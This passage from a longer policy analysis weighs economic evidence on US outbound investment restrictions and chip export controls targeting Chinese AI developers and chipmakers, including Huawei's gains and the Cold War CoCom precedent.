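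Innovation, as measured by patents, did not fall. Exposed start-ups filed about 6.7% more applications than the others after the tariffs began, and the increase was larger where state funds had been more active. The researchers think start-ups were competing for state money by showing how inventive they were, though they admit that some patents may have had little value. The final version of their paper, published in the *Journal of Development Economics*, still finds that government funds kept up their investment while private capital withdrew overall, according to Renmin University of China's *RUC School of Economics lecturer publishes collaborative paper in JDE* (2025).

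These results may not apply directly to AI. The shock was a tariff, not a ban on investment. The study covers only funds that raise money in yuan, so it doesn't show how dollar funds behaved. It also leaves out the investment arms of companies such as Tencent, which have been important backers of Moonshot and DeepSeek. Including them would probably make American money look easier to replace.

State money has drawbacks. ECGI's *The hidden tradeoff in public venture capital* describes a study of 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, which found that government venture programmes increased early-stage investment but seemed to discourage the founding of new companies overall. Capital went disproportionately to the industries that the government favoured, leaving others short. AI is one of the favoured industries, so much of this harm should fall on other industries.

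Wang, who interviewed Chinese investors and start-up employees, concludes that the American rules may slow Chinese AI slightly but won't change the outcome, because funding "is not the binding constraint". She points to signs of too much money. By mid-2023, China had at least 130 large language models, many nearly identical, and Baidu's chief executive called the rush to build them a waste of computing power. In her view, Chinese companies are short of customers, so governments that want to slow them should restrict access to their own markets.

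Wang's evidence is persuasive for the industry as a whole but less so for individual companies, because money spread over 130 models can leave each developer with too little to compete with OpenAI. A shortage of customers also doesn't describe Moonshot and DeepSeek, which had more demand in late 2026 than their chips could serve. But their shortage of chips supports her main point. DeepSeek raised about twice what it had reportedly sought in October, and its users still faced restrictions a month later.

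### What rules on incoming investment suggest

No one seems to have published a causal study of Biden's 2023 order or the rule that took effect in 2025. Economists have studied the opposite kind of restriction, on foreign money coming into the United States and Europe. These studies offer only an analogy, since the start-ups, investors and governments are different, but they show how venture markets react when a group of investors has to leave.

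In 2018, a law known as FIRRMA let the American government review small foreign stakes in start-ups. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), in *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, summarise research by Paine on what followed. Chinese venture firms funded about 39% fewer start-ups in the affected industries than in comparable ones. The total number of start-ups that received venture money fell by 10%, although Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10% of funding rounds. If the only loss had been the Chinese investors' own deals, we would expect a much smaller fall:

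0.39 × 10% ≈ 4%

The fall was larger partly because venture firms invest together. American firms that had often worked with Chinese partners cut their investment in American start-ups by about 29%, compared with their investment elsewhere. Some had relied on those partners for access to the Chinese market. Start-ups that lost a Chinese backer also had more trouble raising their next round, perhaps because new investors wondered why the old one was missing.

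In Europe, screening seems to have put off many more investors than it formally stopped. Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna (2025), in *Investment Screening and Venture Capital*, compared screened and unscreened industries across countries from 2007 to 2022. They estimate that investors would have made about 2,000 more cross-border deals without screening, on top of the 7,200 they did make in the screened industries:

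2,000 ÷ 9,200 ≈ 22% fewer deals

Governments blocked very few deals. Eichenauer and colleagues attribute most of the effect to uncertainty and legal costs. The American rules on investment in China could have a similar effect, because investors must judge each deal themselves.

These results suggest that other investors don't always step in. If the American market, the largest in the world, did not replace a small group of Chinese investors, China might not fully replace American ones. But China has many state funds with instructions to invest in AI, which the United States lacks. Chinese venture firms also had years to adjust as American money left gradually.

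### Do American investors bring know-how?

Some supporters of investment limits care more about the advice and contacts that investors bring than about their cash. *Sarah Bauerle Danzman Statement for the Record* (2024) recommends an "intangible benefits test", which would limit the rules to investments that bring such help. *Ngor Luong Testimony* (2024) also supports a carefully limited programme, aimed at both capital and intangible benefits.

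Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, was sceptical. In an interview for *Outbound Investment Controls* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), he called capital "pretty interchangeable" and said he had seen no rigorous argument that American investors gave Chinese start-ups a big advantage in know-how. A Chinese investor who had trained at an American venture firm might be just as useful, he said. Schneider replied that China's most sought-after start-ups kept taking American money, so they must have been getting some benefit from it.

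That reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. DeepSeek has since raised its money almost entirely in China and gave most investors in its first funding round no votes, so it probably wasn't looking for their advice. But Chinese developers are not entirely free to choose their investors in 2026, since Beijing reportedly told several of them in April not to accept American money without its approval.

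Research shows that knowledge travels with venture investment, but mostly from the start-up to the investor, while American officials worry about the reverse. Paine and colleagues describe a study of foreign companies that bought stakes in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015. After such a deal, patenting in the start-up's field increased in the investor's home country. If American investors learn from Chinese start-ups in the same way, a ban also deprives the United States of some knowledge of Chinese technology.

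Chorzempa told Schneider and Hauser that Patrick McHenry, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee in 2023, had made a similar objection. Washington keeps Chinese investors off the boards of sensitive American companies because they might learn secrets there, so keeping Americans off Chinese boards may protect China's secrets too. The loss is probably modest in AI, because the effect was strongest when the investor's country was behind and because Chinese developers already publish so much.

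A study of biotechnology gives supporters of the restrictions better evidence. Before FIRRMA, American and Chinese start-ups that worked on similar treatments and shared a Chinese investor tended to advance together. Afterwards this pattern weakened, and the Chinese start-ups fell further behind. An investor with stakes in two competitors can apparently pass knowledge between them, so an American fund that backed both an American AI developer and a Chinese one might do the same. But nobody has shown this for AI, and Chinese developers have quicker ways to learn from American models, including distillation.

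Science|Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system* argues more broadly that China has been hurt by losing foreign investors and their advice on how to grow. By 2024, China was producing about two new start-ups a month worth $1 billion or more, 40% of the American rate. But Beijing also cracked down on its technology companies during this period, so the slowdown could be due to either the crackdown or the loss of foreign investors.

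### Did the money leave because of the rules?

The 91% fall in American investment that Rhodium Group estimated had already happened by 2022, before Biden signed the order in August 2023. If the American rules had driven investors out, most of the money should have left after he signed it, or shortly before, when investors could see it coming. Unless some of the money would otherwise have come back, the order could have removed at most the remaining 9% of the 2018 total.

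The fall continued just before the order. In the second quarter of 2023, Chinese start-ups raised about $200 million in deals with American participation, 92% less than a year earlier, according to InvestmentNews' *US venture capitalists gain greater access to China*. American investors were cutting back everywhere at the time, but their deals worldwide fell by only 51%. Deals in China were therefore worth about a sixth of what they would have been if they had followed the worldwide trend:

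0.08 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.16

Investors had other reasons to leave. In 2021, Beijing fined Alibaba a record $2.8 billion and then forced the taxi company Didi to withdraw its shares from the New York exchange. A dispute over auditing led Washington to threaten other Chinese companies with removal from American exchanges. Venture funds make money by selling their shares, usually after a listing, so losing access to New York listings made Chinese start-ups much less attractive. Chen and colleagues found that private funds also pulled back during the trade war as the chances of a listing worsened.

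The rules may still have caused some of the fall. Emily Benson, then at the think tank CSIS, told Schneider and Hauser that the order had been imminent since October 2022, so it could have discouraged deals in the first half of 2023. Wang also finds that between the order and January 2025, when the rule took effect, many foreign firms split off their Chinese businesses, shrank them or left. But expectations of the order can't explain most of a decline that began in 2018.

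Later figures will be just as hard to interpret. Any fall in American investment after April 2026 could be due to Beijing's reported instruction to AI companies, which no Chinese official has confirmed, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. Money from other countries also makes the figures harder to interpret, since the American rules don't apply to most foreign investors. Chinese start-ups in all industries raised $6.6 billion from abroad in the first eight months of 2025, after the rule took effect, according to KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns*.

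In *US Outbound Investment Screening Programme Targeting Investments in Chinese Tech Companies*, Ahmadi expected the rules to have little effect because so many American investors had already left. The timing supports this, but the rules may still have kept investors from returning. Chinese AI boomed in 2026, and Americans who could legally buy shares in Hong Kong showed plenty of interest. Without the rules, some venture funds would probably have tried to join Moonshot's rounds. But Moonshot raised more than it asked for anyway, so it probably didn't get many fewer chips without them.

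Some American investors are still interested in private deals. Treasury estimates that its proposed rules could cover about 200 deals a year, according to The Tribune's *US Treasury proposes expanding investment curbs on Chinese AI, biotech firms*. Treasury based this estimate on about 300 investments by nearly 230 American investors over three years, and allowed for unreported ones. The estimate covers several technologies and countries, so the number of Chinese AI deals must be smaller.

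### The case for the rules

The best argument for the investment rules is that they close a gap in the chip controls. Chorzempa explained it to Schneider and Hauser, although he had doubts about how much American investors contribute. Without the rules, an American company could not sell China an advanced chip or the software to design one, but an American fund could invest in a Chinese company that was trying to make its own. If that company succeeded, China would no longer need American chips and the export controls would stop working. Wiseman and Tang reported a similar argument from Craig Singleton, that capital can speed up military capabilities.

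On this view, the rules can be worthwhile even if they slow Chinese AI very little, because they stop Americans from funding efforts to defeat their own government's policy. The burden is small because few Americans still want to make such investments. The argument is strongest for chipmakers, whose products could directly replace the ones Washington restricts. It is weaker for a company that makes a customer-service chatbot, though the October proposal would also bar investment in such a company.

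The proposed ban would fall most heavily on private deals, including venture investments and stakes bought shortly before a listing, according to The National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). It would therefore mostly affect young companies, and state funds were less willing to make first investments in such companies during the trade war. If the rules slow Chinese AI, they may do so by preventing a future competitor to DeepSeek from starting. This effect would take years to appear in comparisons of Chinese and American models and would be very hard to prove.

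## Do the restrictions speed up China's own chip industry?

Some critics accept that the export controls slow China now but expect them to make it stronger later. The best known, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’* (2025). In 2026 he said that conceding the whole Chinese market had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*.

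Huang is not neutral, because Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China. But CSIS also says the controls are "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent Chinese push for chip independence. Chinese experts made a similar prediction in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), though a state newspaper is unlikely to report that the controls are working.

### How a ban could help Huawei

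Nvidia had nearly 95% of China's AI chip market in early 2021, by Huang's figures. The Associated Press' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports estimates from the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia and Huawei had about 40% each in 2025, and its forecast of 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026. Huawei would gain only 10 of the 32 percentage points Nvidia loses. The rest would go to other companies, presumably mostly smaller Chinese designers, whose combined share would rise from about 20% to 42%. This is what we would expect if Huawei can't make many more chips than it does already.

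Customers are valuable to a chipmaker partly because their purchases fund production, and a chipmaker learns by producing. If the customers of the memory maker CXMT could buy from SK Hynix instead, CXMT would have to pay for that production itself.

Huawei's software also improves with use. Now that DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend chips, for example, the next company can probably switch from Nvidia more easily, and it may not switch back if Nvidia returns to the Chinese market.

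But Huawei is short of memory, so it can't immediately make more chips to meet the extra demand. The ban on Nvidia's chips lets Huawei charge more and gives it a reason to invest, while the separate controls on chipmaking machines and memory make it hard to expand production. The objection that restrictions speed up China's chip industry is therefore stronger against the limits on finished chips than against the limits on chipmaking machines.

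Limits on chipmaking machines can also backfire by sending Chinese buyers to local toolmakers or other countries. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly trade data to study American measures on chip technology. American chip exports fell, but exports of chipmaking machines from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. Such machines help China make the chips it can no longer buy.

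### Would Beijing have done this anyway?

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing set its targets for self-sufficiency in 2014, eight years before the main controls, and that it kept most H200s out even after Washington allowed their export. BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'* cites a Financial Times report that in 2025 China drew up a list of approved chip suppliers that included Huawei and Cambricon but not Nvidia. In April 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Chinese officials were holding back H200 purchases to keep investment in their own industry. So American rules are not the only reason Huawei has so many customers.

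McGuire thought Beijing had almost certainly refused the H20 earlier as a tactic to get permission for better chips. That was plausible in December 2025, but Beijing then got permission for the H200 and blocked most of those too. It may be holding out for Blackwells, though it seems simpler to explain this as Beijing protecting Huawei.

However, the import block may itself be partly a result of the controls. Beijing may have become willing to turn down American chips only because Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply. Nvidia still had nearly the whole market seven years after Beijing set its targets, so plans and subsidies alone had not persuaded Chinese AI companies to buy Chinese chips. Nobody can say how Beijing would have behaved without the controls, but it would probably have moved more slowly.

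Supporters also argue that having to use weaker chips slows China's AI developers, even if Huawei profits. DeepSeek, for example, lost time trying to train models on Chinese hardware. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Selling China enough chips to hold Huawei back would therefore speed up the Chinese models that Washington wants to slow down. McGuire also expected the best American chip to go from five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times by late 2027.

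### What earlier restrictions did to Chinese companies

Economists' studies of earlier American restrictions on Chinese companies have produced conflicting results. The best evidence that controls encourage innovation comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which examines a 2007 rule restricting exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but BIS dropped 18 before it took effect. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

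After the rule, the first group's imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, relative to the second group. Its spending on research and development rose by 49.1%, and its patent applications rose by 41.3%. When the companies were matched more closely, the increase in patent applications remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not. Sales fell by 3.4%, so the extra research did not fully make up for the lost imports, at least by 2013.

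Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361% more patents related to them. That sounds enormous, but it is an increase of 0.07 patents per supplier a year, from a starting level of about 0.02:

0.07 ÷ 3.61 ≈ 0.02

Liu and colleagues also had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule. Some suppliers may have entered the business because of the rule, and firms that tried and failed would be missing, so the true effect on existing suppliers could be smaller than estimated.

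The World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite for companies on the Entity List. It identified 182 Chinese companies from the list in a patent database. The main comparison paired companies added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies from the same industry that had similar patent histories. Being put on the list reduced a company's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when adjusted for quality, as measured by how often later patents cited them.

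The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies with the most patents lost less, as did those in industries where China's technology was already close to that of the United States. Cao and colleagues also looked at unlisted companies in related fields. Those that developed technology for the listed companies' fields filed slightly more patents, which supports the idea that restrictions help domestic suppliers. Those that used technology from the listed companies' fields filed fewer, which suggests that restrictions hurt customers.

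The two studies can both be right. The 2007 rule cut companies off from particular products but not from their other American contacts, so they had good reason to develop replacements. Being on the Entity List can cut a company off from nearly all American technology, and often from American researchers too. Developers like Moonshot have lost access to certain chips, so they are more like the companies Liu and colleagues studied. Huawei and SMIC are both on the Entity List and work in a field where China is still far behind, so the World Bank results are probably a better guide for them.

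Other studies of the Entity List have found mixed results. *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2026) matched listed companies with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022. It found no significant increase in the listed companies' research spending, and their total assets fell. Companies under the strictest licensing policy received more government support, which may have reduced the harm.

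In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that listing caused much larger losses, reducing revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%. They concluded that the companies shrank but generally survived. That conclusion is shaky because the sample included only listed companies with at least three years of data after their listing, so any that closed quickly would be missing. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese companies had enough data. Albertson and colleagues also cite four recent papers in which listed companies' research or patenting increased.

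Patents are a poor measure of progress in chipmaking. Huawei could file thousands of them for ways to work around its lack of EUV machines and still make worse chips than it would have made with the machines. None of these studies measures the output or quality of AI chips, and they mostly cover restrictions that began before October 2022.

### What the controls cost American companies

The last part of the objection is that American companies lose revenue they would have spent on research. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), covers 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which Chinese customers of American suppliers were added to US export-control lists. The cases involved 156 suppliers.

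Suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than the general market would explain, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell, but their capital spending did not fall significantly.

The suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass on restricted goods. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese companies adapted better, finding new Chinese suppliers and buying more from foreign ones that the American rules did not cover.

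The $130 billion is a fall in market value, not a cut in research budgets. Market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years. The figure is also weak evidence about the AI chip controls, because the sample ends in 2022. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* presents the falls in revenue and employment as effects of the October 2022 rules, but most of the events took place earlier.

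CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compares research spending at 30 large chip companies in the two years before and after October 2022. Spending rose 68% at the companies affected by the controls and 27% at the others. The controls are unlikely to have caused the difference, because the affected companies were the ones that sold to AI data centres and so gained most from the AI boom. Their research budgets might have grown even faster with Chinese sales, but the controls did not stop the growth.

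Nvidia wrote down its inventory by $5.5 billion after the US government required a licence for the H20 (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). That was about 2.5% of the almost $216 billion in revenue it reported for the financial year. The lost sales could be much larger, because Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire.

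So far Nvidia has had little trouble replacing its lost sales in China, because other buyers want the chips. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reported in November that the company's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year. Losing the Chinese market will hurt Nvidia more if demand elsewhere weakens, or if Huawei eventually makes enough chips to compete for customers in other countries.

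### The Cold War precedent

From around 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). By the mid-1950s, its controls covered transistors, the basic components of chips.

CoCom's export controls gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Soviet factories had guaranteed customers, state money and good scientists, yet they never caught up. In the late 1960s, Moscow decided to copy IBM's computers, so its engineers spent years reproducing machines that IBM had already sold. Protection from foreign competitors is evidently not enough to create a strong chip industry.

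China is in a much better position to build its own chip industry than the Soviet Union was. It makes a large share of the world's electronics, and its chip designers compete for private customers, while Soviet electronics mainly served the military. Central planning would have held back Soviet chipmaking even without CoCom's export controls, so we can't infer from the Soviet failure how much those controls contributed.

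CoCom's members also agreed on restrictions together, whereas Washington now often acts first and then presses its allies to follow. Crosignani and colleagues point out that Chinese companies bought more machines from ASML after the early American restrictions, and that the Dutch government limited those sales only years later. In the early 1980s, though, a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company evaded CoCom's restrictions and sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers.

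### A delay now or a cutoff later

If the controls delay Chinese AI but also end China's need for foreign chips sooner, Washington has to choose between using its influence now and saving it for later. A hypothetical example shows what the choice depends on.

Suppose that restricting chip sales from today keeps Chinese models four months further behind but makes China self-sufficient in chips in 2032, while selling freely delays self-sufficiency until 2036. The United States could then sell freely until 2032 and stop. Because China would still depend heavily on American chips, this would set its models back by 12 months until 2036.

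| When the most important AI advances come | Delay if the US restricts now | Delay if the US sells until 2032, then stops |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2032 | 4 months | None |
| 2032 to 2035 | None | 12 months |
| 2036 or later | None | None |

Someone who puts a 60% chance on the first period and a 20% chance on the second should expect the same delay from both policies:

0.60 × 4 = 2.4 months

0.20 × 12 = 2.4 months

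If the chances are 80% and 10%, restricting now gives an expected delay of 3.2 months and waiting gives 1.2 months. If they are 30% and 40%, waiting is much better, with an expected delay of 4.8 months compared with 1.2 months for restricting now.

The example probably overstates the case for waiting. China could stockpile chips before a cutoff, as it did with high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, and chips it had already bought would keep working. A self-sufficient China might also still have far less computing power than the United States, so the delay might not fall to zero in 2032. And if Beijing would have reached self-sufficiency in 2032 anyway, waiting gains nothing. But two other points favor waiting. The example leaves out the revenue that American companies would earn from selling, and the present controls may cause a delay of less than four months.

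One compromise would be to sell China chips that are only slightly better than its own, which would take customers from Huawei while preserving most of the American lead. Washington used to follow such a "sliding scale", according to CSIS. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should instead keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Sales of the H20 came close to the older approach, which only works if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy the chips.

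### Has AI progress levelled off?

In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued for looser controls. It started from a *Foreign Affairs* article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who had asked whether AI would speed up towards superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans) or level off for a long time. If it sped up, they wanted controls on every layer of the chip supply chain, "to the limits of enforceability".

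Brookings argued that AI progress had levelled off, with larger models bringing only modest improvements and the leading models hard to tell apart, and that future gains would come from useful applications. If so, a head start of a few years would be worth much less, and the main effect of the controls would be to make American companies lose their place in the world's largest chip market.

That premise is out of date, because the frontier kept advancing in 2026. New American models pushed Kimi K3 well down the rankings within about two months of its release. Brookings also cited Z.ai for building a strong model entirely with Chinese chips, but in November Z.ai postponed its next model because it had less access to advanced chips.

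Fast progress makes the first row of the table more likely, though it does not prove that superintelligence is close. It also makes each month of delay more valuable, because a six-month lag now means a larger gap in ability than it did a few years ago.

Part of the case for looser controls does not depend on a plateau, because American suppliers lose sales and Chinese chips replace theirs either way. Brookings also noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba had built very good models despite the controls, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese developers have relied heavily on smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.

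The strongest remaining argument is that the benefits of AI may depend less on who has the best model than on who uses AI most widely. Widespread use could take decades, even if models improve quickly. In that case, a lead of a few months would matter much less than whether China's chip industry can supply cheap chips to Chinese factories and other countries in the 2030s.
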